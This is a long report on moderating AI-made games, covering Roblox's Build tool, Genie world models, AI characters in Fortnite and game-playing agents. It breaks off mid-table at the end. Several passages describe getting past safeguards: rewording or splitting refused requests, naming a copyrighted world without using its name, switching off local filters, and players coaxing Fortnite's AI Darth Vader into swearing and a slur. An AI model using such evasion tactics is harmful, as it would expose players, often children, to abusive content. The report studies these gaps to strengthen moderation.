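Roblox also lets creators connect other companies' AI assistants, such as Claude, to Studio to work on a game there. Takahashi (2026) reports in *Roblox says more than 80% of its top 100 games used AI* that daily use of this connection grew almost fivefold between the second quarter of 2026 and late October.

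### How many games AI has made

Roblox opened an alpha, or early test version, of Build to the public in New Zealand on July 28, 2026. By late October it had added Singapore, Serbia and Thailand. More than 500,000 people had used the tool and published over 70,000 games, according to Mobilegamer.biz's *Roblox shares fall as it beats billings guidance but growth stalls* (2026). That is about one game for every seven users, so most had published nothing.

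AI has helped people make many more games than it has written itself. In October, creators of more than 80 of Roblox's 100 most-played games used AI to speed up their work. Their use of AI could have been generating a whole map or asking a model to fix one script, so the figure does not show that AI wrote most of these games.

Roblox has named only two hits that were "created almost entirely with AI", *Break and Steal an Egg* and *Huss Valley*. Olson (2026) reports in *A massive AI experiment is playing out in video games* that a game of this kind entered the top 10 by concurrent players in September. Making a game almost entirely with AI can still take a person a lot of work. Vlad Loktev, Roblox's chief creator officer, told Olson that he had written more than a thousand prompts for a game of his own, because models "can't tell you what fun is".

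When AI only helps make a game, somebody usually knows how it works and can answer a moderator's questions, but when AI writes nearly everything, there may be parts that no person has looked at.

Such a game can also find an audience quickly. *Huss Valley* dates from August 31, and by about October 3 it had 6.9 million visits and 55,000 people playing at once, according to the tracking site RoRizz's page on the game. Nothing suggests the game was harmful, but a harmful one that spread as fast could reach millions of people before a month-long investigation ended.

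### What the existing checks can still do

Suppose somebody asks Build to make Harbour Run. Software can still compare the poster on the harbour wall with known abuse material, and a scanner can still search the scripts. The game belongs to an account whose owner has passed an age check. Once the game opens, chat filters, scene scanning and players' reports work as usual, because they depend on what players see and do rather than on who wrote the code.

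Roblox also still runs what it calls a "quick safety check" when a creator taps Publish. If the game fails, a message explains what to fix, and the creator can change it and try again, according to Roblox's *Creating with Build*. A game that passes goes live with "No approval process, no waiting", as Roblox puts it. Software alone presumably does a check this quick.

Roblox has more control over Build games than over handmade ones in one respect, because it decides what the tool can make. Build works best with simple games, such as tapping to collect coins, which have fewer places to hide something than a large 3D world. Roblox could also stop Build from ever writing code that loads new images during play, whereas in a handmade game it has to search for such code after somebody has written it.

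### Who can make these games, and who can play them

Roblox added several safeguards for the alpha, and each has a limit.

| Safeguard | Limit |
|---|---|
| Creators must be at least 9 and pass an age check | A nine-year-old can publish a game to adults |
| Published games are for players aged 16 and over by default | Up to 10 invited testers can be as young as 9 |
| Build refuses requests that break Roblox's rules | The user can reword the request |
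| Every game automatically receives a Moderate label | The label reveals little about the particular game |
| A game needs a content review before players aged 9 to 15 can enter | The review happens only if the creator applies for it |

The automatic label replaces the questionnaire that other creators fill in, so a game about collecting coins gets the same rating as one with frequent fights. This cautious approach keeps Build games away from children under 9. It also prevents dishonest creators from lying on the questionnaire. But the label is right only if Build never makes anything that should be Restricted.

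A creator who adds their own code in Studio loses the automatic label and has to fill in the questionnaire. This makes sense because Roblox can limit what Build writes but not what a person adds afterwards.

Whoever publishes a Build game is responsible for its content, as with any other Roblox game. A nine-year-old can therefore receive a warning for something in a script they did not write and could not have understood, though they can appeal.

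### Checking the prompt

A platform usually has to infer what the creator of a handmade game wanted by looking at its objects and scripts, whereas a creator using Build has put it in writing. The object lists for a wartime battle and a re-creation of a school shooting might look almost the same, but a request to "let me play the gunman" at a named school would be hard to misread, and Roblox can refuse it before the game exists.

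People who expect a refusal can leave out the words that would reveal what they are making. Someone could ask first for a school library, then for characters who hide under the desks, and later for a rifle. Each request is ordinary enough in a game, so a moderation check has to consider them together. Roblox saves each game's prompt history, which makes this possible.

When Build refuses a request, it also usually suggests an alternative, and Roblox advises people to make their idea more original and send it again. That helps a child whose pirate looks too much like a film character, but someone who wants a massacre game can also keep rewording the request. Roblox limits free daily use of Build, but users can pay for more. Roblox could look more closely at accounts with many refusals, as it could with players whose chat messages it repeatedly hides.

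An innocent prompt can also produce a bad result. The creator might ask for flags on the boats and get a hateful symbol on one. Roblox evidently expects some mistakes of this kind, since it provides a button for reporting anything inappropriate that Build makes. Checking only the prompt would miss all such mistakes, so Roblox still needs to inspect the finished flags.

When a creator uses another company's assistant, that company may refuse a harmful request, but Roblox might see only the objects and scripts that arrive in Studio. As more creators connect outside assistants, Roblox's own prompt check may cover a smaller share of AI-made games.

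Some prompts come from players after a game has opened. GamesBeat's *How Dream Racers uses Roblox’s Cube AI to generate playable vehicles* describes *Dream Racers*, a kart-racing game released on September 1 in which players type a few words and Cube makes them a vehicle, such as a "Trumpet Mouse Floral Kart". Nobody could have reviewed that kart before publication, but Roblox could still check the words and then render the kart from several angles before other players see it. Knowing which parts are wheels would do little to help detect an obscene body shape.

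Creators have a commercial reason to add such features. The creator of *Wish Master*, another game that uses Cube during play, told GamesBeat that players who used the feature at least once played three times as long as those who did not. But keen players are more likely to try any feature, so generating objects may not have caused the whole difference.

### What it would cost to play every game

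Having a person play each of the 70,000 Build games for 15 minutes would take 17,500 hours. At an illustrative $20 an hour, that would cost $350,000, or $5 a game. Roblox's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $1.6 billion.

This comes to about 750 games a day over the first three months of the alpha, which 24 people could play if they worked eight hours every day. Epic already reviews about 5,000 Fortnite islands a day. A company of Roblox's size could therefore afford to have people play every new Build game at the present scale.

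Keeping this up would be much harder as Build grew. If the 138 million people who use Roblox each day published games at the same rate as the alpha's users, Roblox would receive about 19 million games every three months. Playing each for 15 minutes would take about 6,500 people. Most players will probably never publish a game, but Build was open in only four countries when it produced the first 70,000 games.

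Updates add to the review work, because creators can keep changing a live game through the chat. Reviewing the original and ten later versions of each of the 70,000 games, at 15 minutes per version, would take 192,500 hours. A reviewer would still not see everything in 15 minutes, although a simple coin game has far fewer states than the role-playing quests in which professional testers missed more than half.

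Moderation takes fewer human hours if software inspects every game and people play only some of them. Suppose the software flags 5% of the 70,000. Playing those 3,500 games takes 875 hours. To estimate what the software missed, people also play a random 1% of the rest, or 665 games, which takes another 166 hours. If two of the 665 are harmful, the software has probably missed about 200 harmful games, though two cases are so few that the true number could be anywhere from about 25 to 700.

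Other sites are also growing rapidly. GRYOnline.pl's *Nie tylko Steam ma problem z grami AI* reports that the number of new game pages on itch.io, where independent developers publish games, doubled in two months to more than 6,000 a day, and links the rise to AI. Playing each new game for 15 minutes would keep about 190 people busy, a heavy burden for a small company. Astrocade, a platform for AI-generated games, already has 10 million monthly users (Zwiezen, 2026, *AI-Generated Games Platform Already Has 10 Million Monthly Users*).

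Complaints about this flood are often about quality. *No Thanks, Roblox, I Do Not Want An AI 'Explosion Of Content'* (Valentine, 2026) calls it a "firehose of AI-assisted games". Roblox answers that it recommends games players return to, so poor ones will stay out of sight. "If no one plays it—no one can find it," Roblox said when it announced Build.

This ranking filters for quality, not safety, and it does not stop people from sharing a link to a massacre game. GamesBeat's *Roblox Build enables creators to build one-shot mobile games with AI* reports that when a reporter asked how many games one person could make, Roblox said only that it would share more later. A limit would at least slow down someone who wanted to publish the same forbidden game repeatedly.

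### Near-copies

Copying was common on Roblox before Build. A critic in PCGamesN's *Roblox brings 4D creation tools to its open-source AI model* described people there "churning out iterative copies of the same game". Olson reports that some players fear AI will bring more clones. That seems likely, since thousands of people will ask for much the same coin game, but nobody appears to have measured it.

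For a moderator, near-copies can save work. Software can break each game's scripts into short fragments and calculate how many of them two games share:

similarity = fragments in both games / fragments in either game

If two games have 1,000 fragments each and share 990, their similarity is 990 / 1,010, or 98%. A person can play one and then check only what differs in the other. If Build has made the same mistake in hundreds of games, Roblox can also find and correct those games together.

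However, the few fragments that differ may contain all the harm. Ten such fragments could be enough to put the names of murdered children above the characters' heads. Moderators should therefore check the differences rather than automatically approve a new game because it is very similar to an approved one.

AI also makes it easier to bring back a banned game in a form that matching software does not recognise. A creator who uploads the same files again risks an exact match, but sending the same prompts again may produce new shapes, images and scripts that do the same thing. Roblox mentions saved prompts as a way to recreate a game quickly. It could compare new prompts with those behind games it has removed, but only for games made with its own tool.

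### Code that the creator has not read

Build's users do not need to read or write code, and many could not understand it, so they might not know that a feature is unsafe. Suppose the creator of Harbour Run asks for a noticeboard where players can leave messages. On Roblox, the game's own code has to send such messages through the platform's filter. If the generated script skipped that step, insults would appear on the board even though the chat filter was working.

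Creators have long added ready-made scripts from Roblox's shared library without reading them, so this problem is not entirely new, but AI extends it from single parts to whole games. Creators also need to know the most extreme content a player could encounter to answer the maturity questionnaire accurately, which is one practical reason to label Build games automatically.

Intent also becomes harder to judge. A hidden room full of forbidden posters in a handmade game is strong evidence that the creator wanted it there. In an AI-written game, the model may have added the room without being asked, so Roblox would need to check the prompts before banning anyone. Removing the game would protect players whether or not the creator asked for the room.

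A platform could partly make up for the creator's ignorance by running its own tests on the code, for example by posting a banned word on every noticeboard and checking that the filter hides it. This would be easier for Build games than for handmade ones if Build tends to write the same feature in similar ways.

### Generated scenes with few labelled objects

Some tools generate a place without the rest of a game. Marble, from World Labs, turns a description or a picture into a 3D scene that people can move through. It can store the scene as Gaussian splats, which are huge numbers of small, coloured, partly transparent blobs that together look like solid surfaces. Once made, the scene stays the same, but its data may have no separate entries for the harbour wall, the poster or the boats.

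A fixed scene is easier to inspect than a game in that it has only one state. Software can place a virtual camera at many points and run an image classifier on the views. If the harbour is 100 metres square and the camera stops every 5 metres, there are 400 positions. Eight pictures from each make 3,200, which would take less than three minutes at 20 pictures a second. The scan could still miss small or enclosed details, such as a symbol inside a cupboard.

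The missing labels also make it harder to act on what the software finds. An obscene poster may be only a patch of coloured blobs on a wall, with no asset ID a moderator could use to delete it or search for copies. Someone has to cut out that patch or generate the scene again. Software can try to divide the scene into objects, but it will sometimes put the edges in the wrong place.

If a creator imports the scene into a game engine and adds weapons and a score counter, the platform can read the scripts for those additions as usual. But it still has to look at pictures of the scene to tell whether the building is an invented school or a copy of a real one.

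Roblox plans to build its own model that will generate whole scenes from one prompt. It describes these scenes as "editable and playable", which suggests that they will contain separate objects. If so, Roblox could inspect and remove those objects as it does in handmade games.

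## What changes when a model generates the world as the player moves?

When a scene has separate objects, a platform can inspect and delete them one by one. A world model may produce only pictures and sound. If such a model generated Harbour Run, the player could see a lighthouse and steer towards it, but no file would contain a lighthouse object that the platform could inspect or delete.

### How a world model makes each frame

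Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025), in *Genie 3*, describe a Google DeepMind model that generates a world at 24 frames a second. Each frame depends on the prompt, the earlier frames and what the player does:

next frame = model(prompt, earlier frames, player's action)

If the prompt asks for a fishing harbour at dawn, the model first draws the harbour. When the player presses the key to move forward, the model draws the same harbour from slightly closer. It then uses that frame and all the earlier ones to draw the next frame.

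The earlier frames serve as the world's memory. A player who turns away from the lighthouse and then looks back should see the same lighthouse, so the model has to redraw it from frames that showed it. Genie 3 could do this for about a minute. Oasis, a Minecraft-like world model released in 2024, based each frame on the one before, and a frame full of sky contains almost no information about the ground. Willison notes in *Genie 2* that looking straight up was enough to make Oasis replace the surroundings with a new world.

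Small errors also accumulate, because each frame carries over faults from earlier ones. If every frame came out 0.1% darker than the last, the picture would lose about three quarters of its brightness over the 1,440 frames in a minute (1 − 0.999^1440). Genie 3's picture does occasionally darken during a session, according to Google's *Get started with Project Genie*, though the cause may be different.

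### What Genie 4 can do

Google DeepMind announced the next version, Genie 4, on October 27, 2026, but at first only selected testers could use it (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, *Genie 4*, 2026). On November 18, Google opened it to subscribers to AI Ultra, one of its paid plans, through a web app called Project Genie (Rivas and Kumar, *Genie 4 is now available*, 2026). Developers got access a day later (Google, *Genie 4 is now available on the Gemini API*, 2026), so they can now build the model into their own apps.

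In Genie 4, a player starts a world with a description, a picture or both. During play, they can move with the keyboard and type changes, such as a storm or a new character. Genie 4 also generates sound, including the voices of characters who talk to the player. *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (Gangwar, 2026) explains that a separate Gemini model breaks complicated requests into steps, monitors the scene as it appears, and revises the steps if the player asks for something unplanned.

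Sessions are short. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* gives a limit of around a minute of continuous interaction. *谷歌向开发者开放世界模型Genie 4* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports a maximum of 120 seconds for developers, with the most consistent results in the first 45 to 90 seconds, and a price of about $6.05 a minute.

A short session limits how far a scene can develop, but this protection may not last. In January 2026, Project Genie limited worlds made with Genie 3 to 60 seconds. By November, Google had raised the limit to three minutes and let users link several worlds.

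Google DeepMind also lists interactions among several users in a shared world as an unsolved research problem. So for now, the main concern is what the model shows one player, rather than what strangers do to each other.

### What a moderator can no longer inspect

凤凰网 reports that Genie 4 generates frames from a rolling window of recent material and builds no lasting 3D objects. A moderator therefore has no data model to search. An obscene poster also has no asset ID to trace it by, as in some of Marble's scenes.

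There are also no game scripts to read. No line of code adds ten coins when the player delivers a parcel. If the coin counter goes up, the model probably learned that pattern from its training data. A moderator can no longer look up what earns points and has to work it out from the prompt and what happens on the screen, which makes it harder to tell a wartime battle from a massacre game.

There is also no finished game to approve. A reviewer can try the prompt but sees only what the model generates along their own route, and the next player may take a different one. Nobody can re-enter a session after it ends, so if a player complains about something behind the lighthouse, the moderator cannot go and look.

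Generating the world during play also helps moderators, because nobody can build a secret cellar in advance if it does not exist until a player opens its door. The platform also generates every picture it sends to the player, so it can record exactly what it sent. On Roblox, by contrast, a script can show one player a poster that the server never recorded.

Developers could still hide triggers in their apps. An app could wait until the player sounds the foghorn seven times, then instruct Genie 4 to cover the harbour in obscene posters. Google would receive that instruction and could refuse it, but might not see the code that sent it.

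### Training data, prompts and reference images

Developers can first try to prevent harm before anyone uses the model, by removing sexual or very bloody videos from the training data so that the model has fewer examples to imitate. This should work best for material that looks distinctive. It would do much less to prevent a massacre game, because streets, rifles and falling figures also appear in ordinary war films.

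The next safeguard is a filter on prompts. In an early test of Project Genie, The Verge generated worlds that resembled Nintendo's Super Mario and The Legend of Zelda, according to TechSpot. Content filters later blocked prompts for such worlds because of concerns about other companies' intellectual property.

Blocking a prompt does not remove what the model has learned. Someone could leave out Mario's name and ask for a moustached plumber who jumps over green pipes. The Nintendo case concerns copyright, but a filter that blocks a school's name would have the same weakness if a user could describe the building or upload a photo of it.

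Some of Genie 4's limitations currently make prompts more useful to a moderator. Google DeepMind notes that legible text often appears only when the player includes it in the initial description, so someone who wanted murdered children's names to float above the characters' heads, as in the Sandy Hook game on Roblox, would probably have to type the names. The model also cannot reproduce real places with perfect accuracy. Both protections will weaken as the model improves, and even a crude copy of a school may be recognisable enough to hurt the victims' families.

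A platform can check a reference image like any other upload. In Project Genie, users can also preview and edit a picture of their world before entering it (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, *Project Genie*, 2026). The platform can check this picture too, before play begins, when a delay of a second or two matters little.

A harmless first picture can still lead to a harmful world. A photograph of a school corridor and a request for a first-person game with a rifle are each harmless, but together they suggest a school shooting. Older models often misjudged such pairs in tests by Palaskar and colleagues, and their task was easier in one respect because the images did not move. In a generated world, the checker also has to predict what the player will do.

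### Instructions given during play

A typed instruction takes about one to two seconds to change the scene in Genie 4, according to guidance from Google that 凤凰网 quotes second-hand. A 200-millisecond check fits easily into that wait, so a platform can examine every typed change before the model carries it out.

The checker needs the scene as well as the words, because "Make everyone lie down" is ordinary in a yoga class but alarming in front of a gunman. As with Build, the checker also needs the earlier instructions.

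The Gemini model that plans complicated events could help with moderation. Google uses it to keep a scene on track, so it already has to combine the request with what is on the screen. If it writes its next step in words, such as "the crowd runs from the gunman", the platform could run a safety check on that step before it appears in any frame, then refuse it or replace it with a harmless one.

Pressing the key to move a boat forward is harmless in itself, whether the boat is heading for a pier or a swimmer, and blocking the key would make the world unplayable. Moderation depends on how the model draws the collision, so it requires checking the frames.

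### Checking frames before the player sees them

At 24 frames a second, the model generates about five more frames during a 200-millisecond check (24 × 0.2 = 4.8). The platform can hold each frame back until its check is complete, or show frames immediately and stop the session if a check fails.

If the platform ran about five checks at once, it could hold frames back and still deliver 24 a second. Play would run at normal speed, but each frame would arrive 0.2 seconds late. Genie 4 already takes 0.2 to 0.5 seconds to respond to a key press on a fast connection.

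| Time per check | Frames generated meanwhile | Response to a key press if frames are held back |
|---|---|---|
| 40 milliseconds | About 1 | 0.24 to 0.54 seconds |
| 200 milliseconds | About 5 | 0.4 to 0.7 seconds |
| 1 second | 24 | 1.2 to 1.5 seconds |

Players would probably notice the extra 200 milliseconds. 凤凰网 reports that the controls already lag noticeably when the round trip to the server takes more than 150 milliseconds.

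If the platform shows frames immediately, the player sees about a fifth of a second of harmful content before the platform can react. That may be acceptable for a badly drawn injury, but much less so for sexual imagery shown to a child. As a compromise, the platform could hold frames back only when something raises the risk, such as a suspicious instruction, so that most players would notice no delay.

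Some harm takes longer to recognise because it depends on movement. If a classifier needs two seconds of video to distinguish a dance from a sexual act, and another 200 milliseconds to judge it, the player will have seen about 53 frames by then. Delaying the picture by 2.2 seconds would make steering a boat almost impossible.

Sound has the same problem. Software may need a whole sentence to recognise a threat, and delaying only the sound would put it out of sync with the picture. If a system first wrote a character's lines as text, a filter could check them before anyone heard them. Genie 4 generates sound directly with the world, so there may not always be text to check.

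Even when a check catches a bad frame in time, hiding that frame may not be enough. The model generates later frames from earlier ones, so an obscene poster that remains in its memory is likely to reappear. The platform would have to go back to a point before the poster appeared and regenerate the world from there, possibly with an added instruction to keep the wall blank.

Checking every frame would also produce many false alarms. A minute contains 1,440 frames, so with a false positive rate of one in 1,000 and independent errors, 76% of harmless minutes would contain at least one flag (1 − 0.999^1440). The real share would be lower because neighbouring frames are alike. Checking one frame a second would reduce the share to about 6%, but it could miss brief content, as periodic captures on Roblox can.

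A false alarm does less damage here than on Roblox, where closing a game instance ends the session for everyone in it. In a generated world it affects only one player, and the platform could rewind the game a few seconds instead of ending the session.

Checking these worlds is cheap compared with generating them. At the illustrative wage of $20 an hour used earlier, a person could watch a one-minute recording for 33 cents, about 5% of the $6.05 that a developer pays to generate that minute. If the price of generation fell to 10 cents a minute, watching would cost more than three times as much as generating the world. Human review of every session may therefore be affordable only while world models remain expensive. Many players would also dislike having someone watch what they did alone.

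### Testing a world that is different every time

Google DeepMind reports that it tested Genie 4 internally for harmful content before the launch and gave trusted partners early access for feedback. It describes the safeguards as strict and consistent with those on its other models. Its page for the model gives no error rates, so outsiders cannot tell from it how often harmful requests succeed or how often innocent players see something harmful.

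Tests of ordinary video generators cover only part of that question. A tester can give such a model a prompt, perhaps with a picture, and judge the finished clip, but a world model's output also depends on what the player does. A player who can choose among five actions every half-second has 5^120 possible sequences of actions in a minute, a number with 84 digits. Most lead to similar scenes, but a safe result from one sequence is weak evidence that an unusual one will also be safe.

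A good score on clips could be misleading for other reasons too. A filter that needs a full ten-second clip to recognise a massacre would be no use in a live world. A clip also has no player who can see a refusal, reword the request and carry on from the same scene. And because errors build up, a world that stays within the rules for ten seconds may break them after ninety.

Testers can partly address this by playing the same prompt many times. If 300 randomly chosen one-minute sessions contained nothing harmful, testers could be 95% confident that the true rate for that kind of play is below 1%. At Google's price, those sessions would cost about $1,800. Developers on the highest paid tier can run ten sessions at once, so the test would take about half an hour.

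That result would apply only to players who behave like the testers. Someone trying to produce a massacre would choose actions and instructions that random play almost never includes, so a platform also needs testers who try to get past the safeguards.

### Session records and sharing

Because nobody can return to a finished session, its recording is the best evidence of what the player saw. The prompt, typed instructions and key presses help show whether the player asked for it. They may not be enough to recreate the scene, because the same inputs can give different results if the model uses random numbers. To repeat a session exactly, a platform would probably also need those numbers and the same version of the model.

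Recordings can reveal a lot about someone. A person exploring a world alone may upload a picture of their home or act out something they would never do in front of others. Google says Project Genie users can delete their data or export a copy at any time. Deletion protects their privacy, but if it removed the only recording, a moderator could no longer settle a later complaint. Platforms could delete most recordings quickly and keep only those that a player reports or a classifier flags, but they would lose evidence of harm that nobody noticed at the time.

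A moderator should also check whether anyone saw the flagged frames. 凤凰网 reports that, for developers who use Genie 4, closing the web page does not immediately stop the model. The app has to tell Google's server to end the session. A recording might therefore include a harmful scene that the model generated after the player left.

Platforms get another chance to moderate content when users share it. Project Genie lets users download videos of their explorations. A downloaded video is complete, so a site that receives it can scan the whole file before publishing it and match later copies against it. The methods developed for social media work well for these videos.

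Shared prompts are harder to moderate. In Project Genie, users can explore a curated gallery of worlds and "remix" them by building on their prompts. Each person who opens a shared world can have a different experience. If a prompt produced something harmful in one session out of 1,000, a reviewer who tried it ten times would have a 99% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If 50,000 people played it, about 50 would see the harmful version.

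A platform should therefore test a prompt more thoroughly as its audience grows, and keep checking the generated frames after approving the prompt. It should also treat each remix as a new prompt, because one added sentence can turn a quiet school into the scene of an attack.

### Marking generated worlds

Google marks all of Genie 4's video and sound with SynthID, a watermark that software can detect but people do not notice. The watermark helps identify recordings after they leave the platform. If a realistic clip of a shooting spreads on social media, a detected watermark is strong evidence that an AI model made it.

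A watermark doesn't show whether content is harmful. A clip of a quiet harbour and a clip of a massacre can carry the same kind of mark, so a moderator still has to judge the pictures. A missing watermark is also weak evidence that a clip is real, because the model that made it may not add watermarks, and editing or heavy compression can damage them.

To trace a harmful clip to its maker, a platform could give each session its own hidden code and match the clip to the account that produced it. This would help the platform find someone who kept generating massacre videos, but it would also let the platform identify someone who anonymously shared a harmless clip, such as political satire.

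An invisible mark does not help the player during play. A child who confuses a generated street with a real one needs a visible label or a spoken explanation.

### Models that run on a player's own computer

The checks on prompts, frames and sessions depend on the model running on a company's servers. If a player downloads a world model and runs it at home, no platform needs to receive the prompts or frames. There may be no age check, and the only recording may be one the player chooses to make.

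The developer can include a prompt filter and a frame classifier with the download, but those are separate programs, and a user who controls the computer can often switch them off. The same applies to a watermark that separate software adds after the model draws the frame.

Safeguards inside the model are harder to remove. If the developer left sexual videos out of the training data, deleting a filter does not give the model what it would have learned from them. The user could train the model further on their own videos, but this takes data, computing power and some skill. Filtering the training data therefore matters more for a model that people can download than for one that stays on Google's servers, where several later checks can catch what the filtering misses.

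Speed currently limits what people can do at home. To match Genie 4's frame rate, a computer has to generate a frame every 41.7 milliseconds, and running a safety classifier on the same hardware leaves less time for each one. Users can accept a lower resolution or frame rate, and faster computers will reduce the problem. But on a slow machine, a classifier that makes the game stutter gives even well-meaning users a reason to disable it.

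Some control remains outside the model. A site that distributes world models can refuse to host one trained to produce abuse material, and parents can restrict which programs a child may install. If the player uploads a recording, the platform can check it like any other video. None of these measures detects what an adult generates and never shares, and detecting that would require monitoring people's private computers.

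Local generation could also weaken the checks on hosted worlds. If Google refuses a prompt, the user can try it on their own machine, where no company's server records repeated attempts. They might then upload the result to a hosted platform as a reference image or a video. The platform would have to judge the file without a prompt history to show what its maker wanted.

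## What changes when characters, players and inspectors are AI agents?

AI can also take over a single role in an ordinary game. In Harbour Run, a model could speak as the harbour master, steer one of the boats, or search the islands for forbidden posters. The last two jobs need an agent, a model that chooses its own actions over many steps.

### How an AI character produces a reply

Epic Games' *Bring NPCs to Life with AI-Powered Conversations* (2026) describes a tool for putting AI characters into Fortnite islands. The creator writes a persona that tells the model who the character is, what he knows and how he behaves, then picks a voice. When a player speaks, a language model processes the audio and writes a reply, and a voice model from ElevenLabs reads it aloud.

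The game's code can add facts to the harbour master's instructions during play, such as "this player has delivered 12 parcels". The model can also return a value that the code acts on, so the harbour master could open a gate once a player has persuaded him.

A platform can therefore check the persona before publication, and check the player's words and the character's written reply during play. A filter is most useful on the written reply, because it can block the reply before anyone hears it.

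There is usually time for this check. *LLM-based NPCs in Video Games* (Mian, Bradbury and colleagues, 2026) reviews 42 papers on AI characters and similar agents. Replies from large models running in the cloud took between 2.6 and 15 seconds, so a 200-millisecond filter would add at most 8% to the wait. Many of these models are old, and the filter's delay will matter more as replies get faster.

Researchers have rarely built such filters. In 37 of the 42 papers, they put rules for the character in the model's instructions, but players can often get the model to break those rules. Only two of the systems had safeguards that ran during play. Players of *Vaudeville*, a mystery game, deliberately got its characters to break their rules and shared the methods that worked.

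In a more cautious design, the model writes several versions of each line before launch, and a simple program chooses among them during play. A moderator can then read everything the harbour master might say, but the character cannot answer a question nobody expected.

### What happened with Darth Vader

On May 16, 2025, Epic added an AI Darth Vader to Fortnite that used the voice of actor James Earl Jones, with his family's approval. PC Gamer's *Fortnite added an AI-powered Darth Vader* reports that the character answered voice and text chat from nearby players.

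Players soon got Fortnite's AI Darth Vader to swear. When the streamer LoserFruit asked him a question about food that included a swear word, he repeated the question and then complained about the vulgarity, according to Robots Over Dinosaurs' *Fortnite's AI Darth Vader Has Only Been Live For An Hour*. Epic said it changed the system within 30 minutes, GamesRadar+'s *Fortnite adds a generative AI Darth Vader* reports.

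In another clip, Vader appeared to use an anti-gay slur, according to Game File's *AI Darth Vader curses in Fortnite, prompting Epic to rush some clean-up*. PinkNews' *Fortnite issues fix after players make AI-powered Darth Vader use homophobic slurs* (2025) quotes Epic saying that one reply was a response to a player's prompt about "carcinogens". Epic changed the system again to prevent that reply.

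A list of banned words applied to the written reply should have caught the repeated swear word. The prompt about carcinogens is harder to guard against, because a player can lead a model towards an offensive answer without typing anything offensive.

Epic could act quickly because it controlled the character everywhere he appeared. It did not have to find hundreds of copies or persuade anyone to behave better. But half an hour was long enough for clips to spread, and blocking one reply can leave other ways to get a similar one.

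### The rules Epic and Roblox set for creators

Soon afterwards, Epic announced that it would give creators the technology behind Vader (*State of Unreal 2025 Highlights for Fortnite Creators*). Creators could test it from April 2026, and by July they could publish islands that used it, according to Epic Games' *41.30 Fortnite Ecosystem Updates and Release Notes*. Epic did not let creators edit the voices and personas of some of its own characters.

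The table compares Epic Games' *Fortnite Developer Rules* (2026) and its documentation, *LLM Conversations in Unreal Editor for Fortnite*, with Roblox's *Games with Generative AI*.

| | Fortnite | Roblox |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted characters | No romantic partners or medical or mental health advisers | Adults only if the game is mainly for open-ended chat with AI, or if the AI remembers earlier sessions |
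| Children's access | A parent can switch on communication with AI | Depends on the game's maturity rating |
| Who checks replies | Epic's filters | Roblox for its own AI tools; the creator for other companies' tools |
| If a player mentions self-harm | The character directs them to professional help | The character must encourage them to seek support |

Roblox also requires a notice that the player is talking to AI, both at the start of a conversation and throughout it. Creators who use another company's model must still send its text through Roblox's chat service. The service's filter should catch swear words, but the creator remains responsible for any reply that gets past it.

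Roblox's adults-only rule does not appear to apply to an AI harbour master who forgets each player between sessions, in a game mainly about parcels, even if a child talks to him for two hours every evening. California's companion-chatbot law might not cover him either.

### Who is at fault when a player provokes a character?

Roblox does not penalise players when its own AI tools produce something forbidden in response to a harmless request. A player who asks an AI harbour master for directions and gets a slur in reply has done nothing wrong.

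The player is more clearly at fault if they trick him into shouting the slur at everyone on the pier, and a platform could reasonably treat the slur as if the player had said it. A creator who designed a persona to insult people would also be at fault. The platform should block the reply in every case, because the people on the pier hear the same word whoever caused it.

To tell these cases apart, moderators need the player's words as well as the character's. In a shared game, they may also need the character's earlier conversations. Mian and colleagues warn that one player can change a character's state in ways that affect everyone who meets him later in the session. For example, someone could teach the harbour master an insulting nickname for the next arrival, and he would then use it even if that player greeted him politely.

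When a player reports a character in Fortnite, Epic receives a text log of the conversation. It does not otherwise store transcripts. This protects players' privacy, but if a log shows that someone used a trick on a character, Epic cannot search unreported conversations for other uses of it.

### Attachment is different from one bad reply

Mian and colleagues imagine a game in which a million players each have 50 exchanges a day with AI characters. If one reply in 100,000 were harmful, players would receive 500 harmful replies a day. A better filter could reduce that number.

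A child can become attached to a character who never breaks a rule. Suppose the harbour master tells a lonely child every evening that he enjoyed their company and hopes they will stay a little longer. Each reply is kind, so there are no grounds for a filter that checks replies one at a time to block any of them. *SaplingGuard* (2026), a paper on teenagers and language models, criticises existing safety research for mostly using a young person's profile as a fixed test condition, even though risk can change over a conversation.

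Children may be especially open to this. *Safe-Child-LLM* (2025) cites research on chatbots and toys in which young users often trusted AI too much and believed it had more agency than it did. Mian and colleagues' review included a child-safety game, but nobody had tested how it responded to hostile players. There appears to be no good evidence on how children become attached to AI characters in user-built games.

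Usage figures could give an early warning, but averages can hide the children most at risk. Epic shows creators the average number of interactions per player who uses the feature. If 99 players each speak to the harbour master five times and one speaks to him 500 times, the average is about ten. Creators may also welcome a rising average as a sign that players like the character.

Limits on memory and time address attachment more directly than filters do. They also don't require anyone to decide which friendly sentence went too far, but they would frustrate players who simply enjoy a long story.

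### Agents that play unfamiliar games

*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind agent that plays as a person would, seeing only the screen and controlling the keyboard and mouse. Its core is a small Gemini model that DeepMind trained further on recordings of people playing.

In games it had trained on, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor and came close to experienced human players. In Minecraft, which it had not trained on, it completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories. Human newcomers also found the tasks hard. People who had never played Minecraft succeeded at about 19% of a sample of the tasks on their first attempt, and newcomers to the Viking game *ASKA* at about 32%.

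SIMA Team warns against comparing these scores too closely, because people often ran out of time while the agent often explored badly. *Deepmind's latest AI agent learns by exploring unfamiliar games and AI-built worlds*, in The Decoder, reports that SIMA 2 also struggled with long tasks and had a limited memory. But the agent could find its way around photorealistic worlds generated by Genie 3, even though it had trained only in games and research simulations.

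Newer agents can manage much longer tasks when they receive information directly from the game. Maniar and Banatt (2026), in *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting*, connected ordinary language models to an unpublished role-playing game made for research. Told only to win, agents using five different models completed the main quest, playing alone for 45 minutes or more. The game was easier for them than for a normal player because their character could not die and won every fight instantly.

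DeepMind is being careful about putting agents among real players. Its research with the makers of the space game *EVE Online* starts in an offline copy, and the partners would consider the live game only once the agents are mature (Moufarek and Bolton, 2026, *From Atari to EVE Online*).

Other people may bring agents into games without the platform's permission. An agent that needs only a screen and a keyboard could, in principle, join any game its owner can play. It might look like an ordinary player to the platform, and an age check would show only that its owner is an adult.

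### Which sanctions still work on an agent?

Roblox's warnings and suspensions give people a reason to change, and its voice-chat suspensions reduced repeat offences for a while. An AI agent may obey an on-screen warning, but unless it remembers the warning, it may repeat the offence in the next session.

| Sanction | What it assumes | Possible replacement for agents |
|---|---|---|
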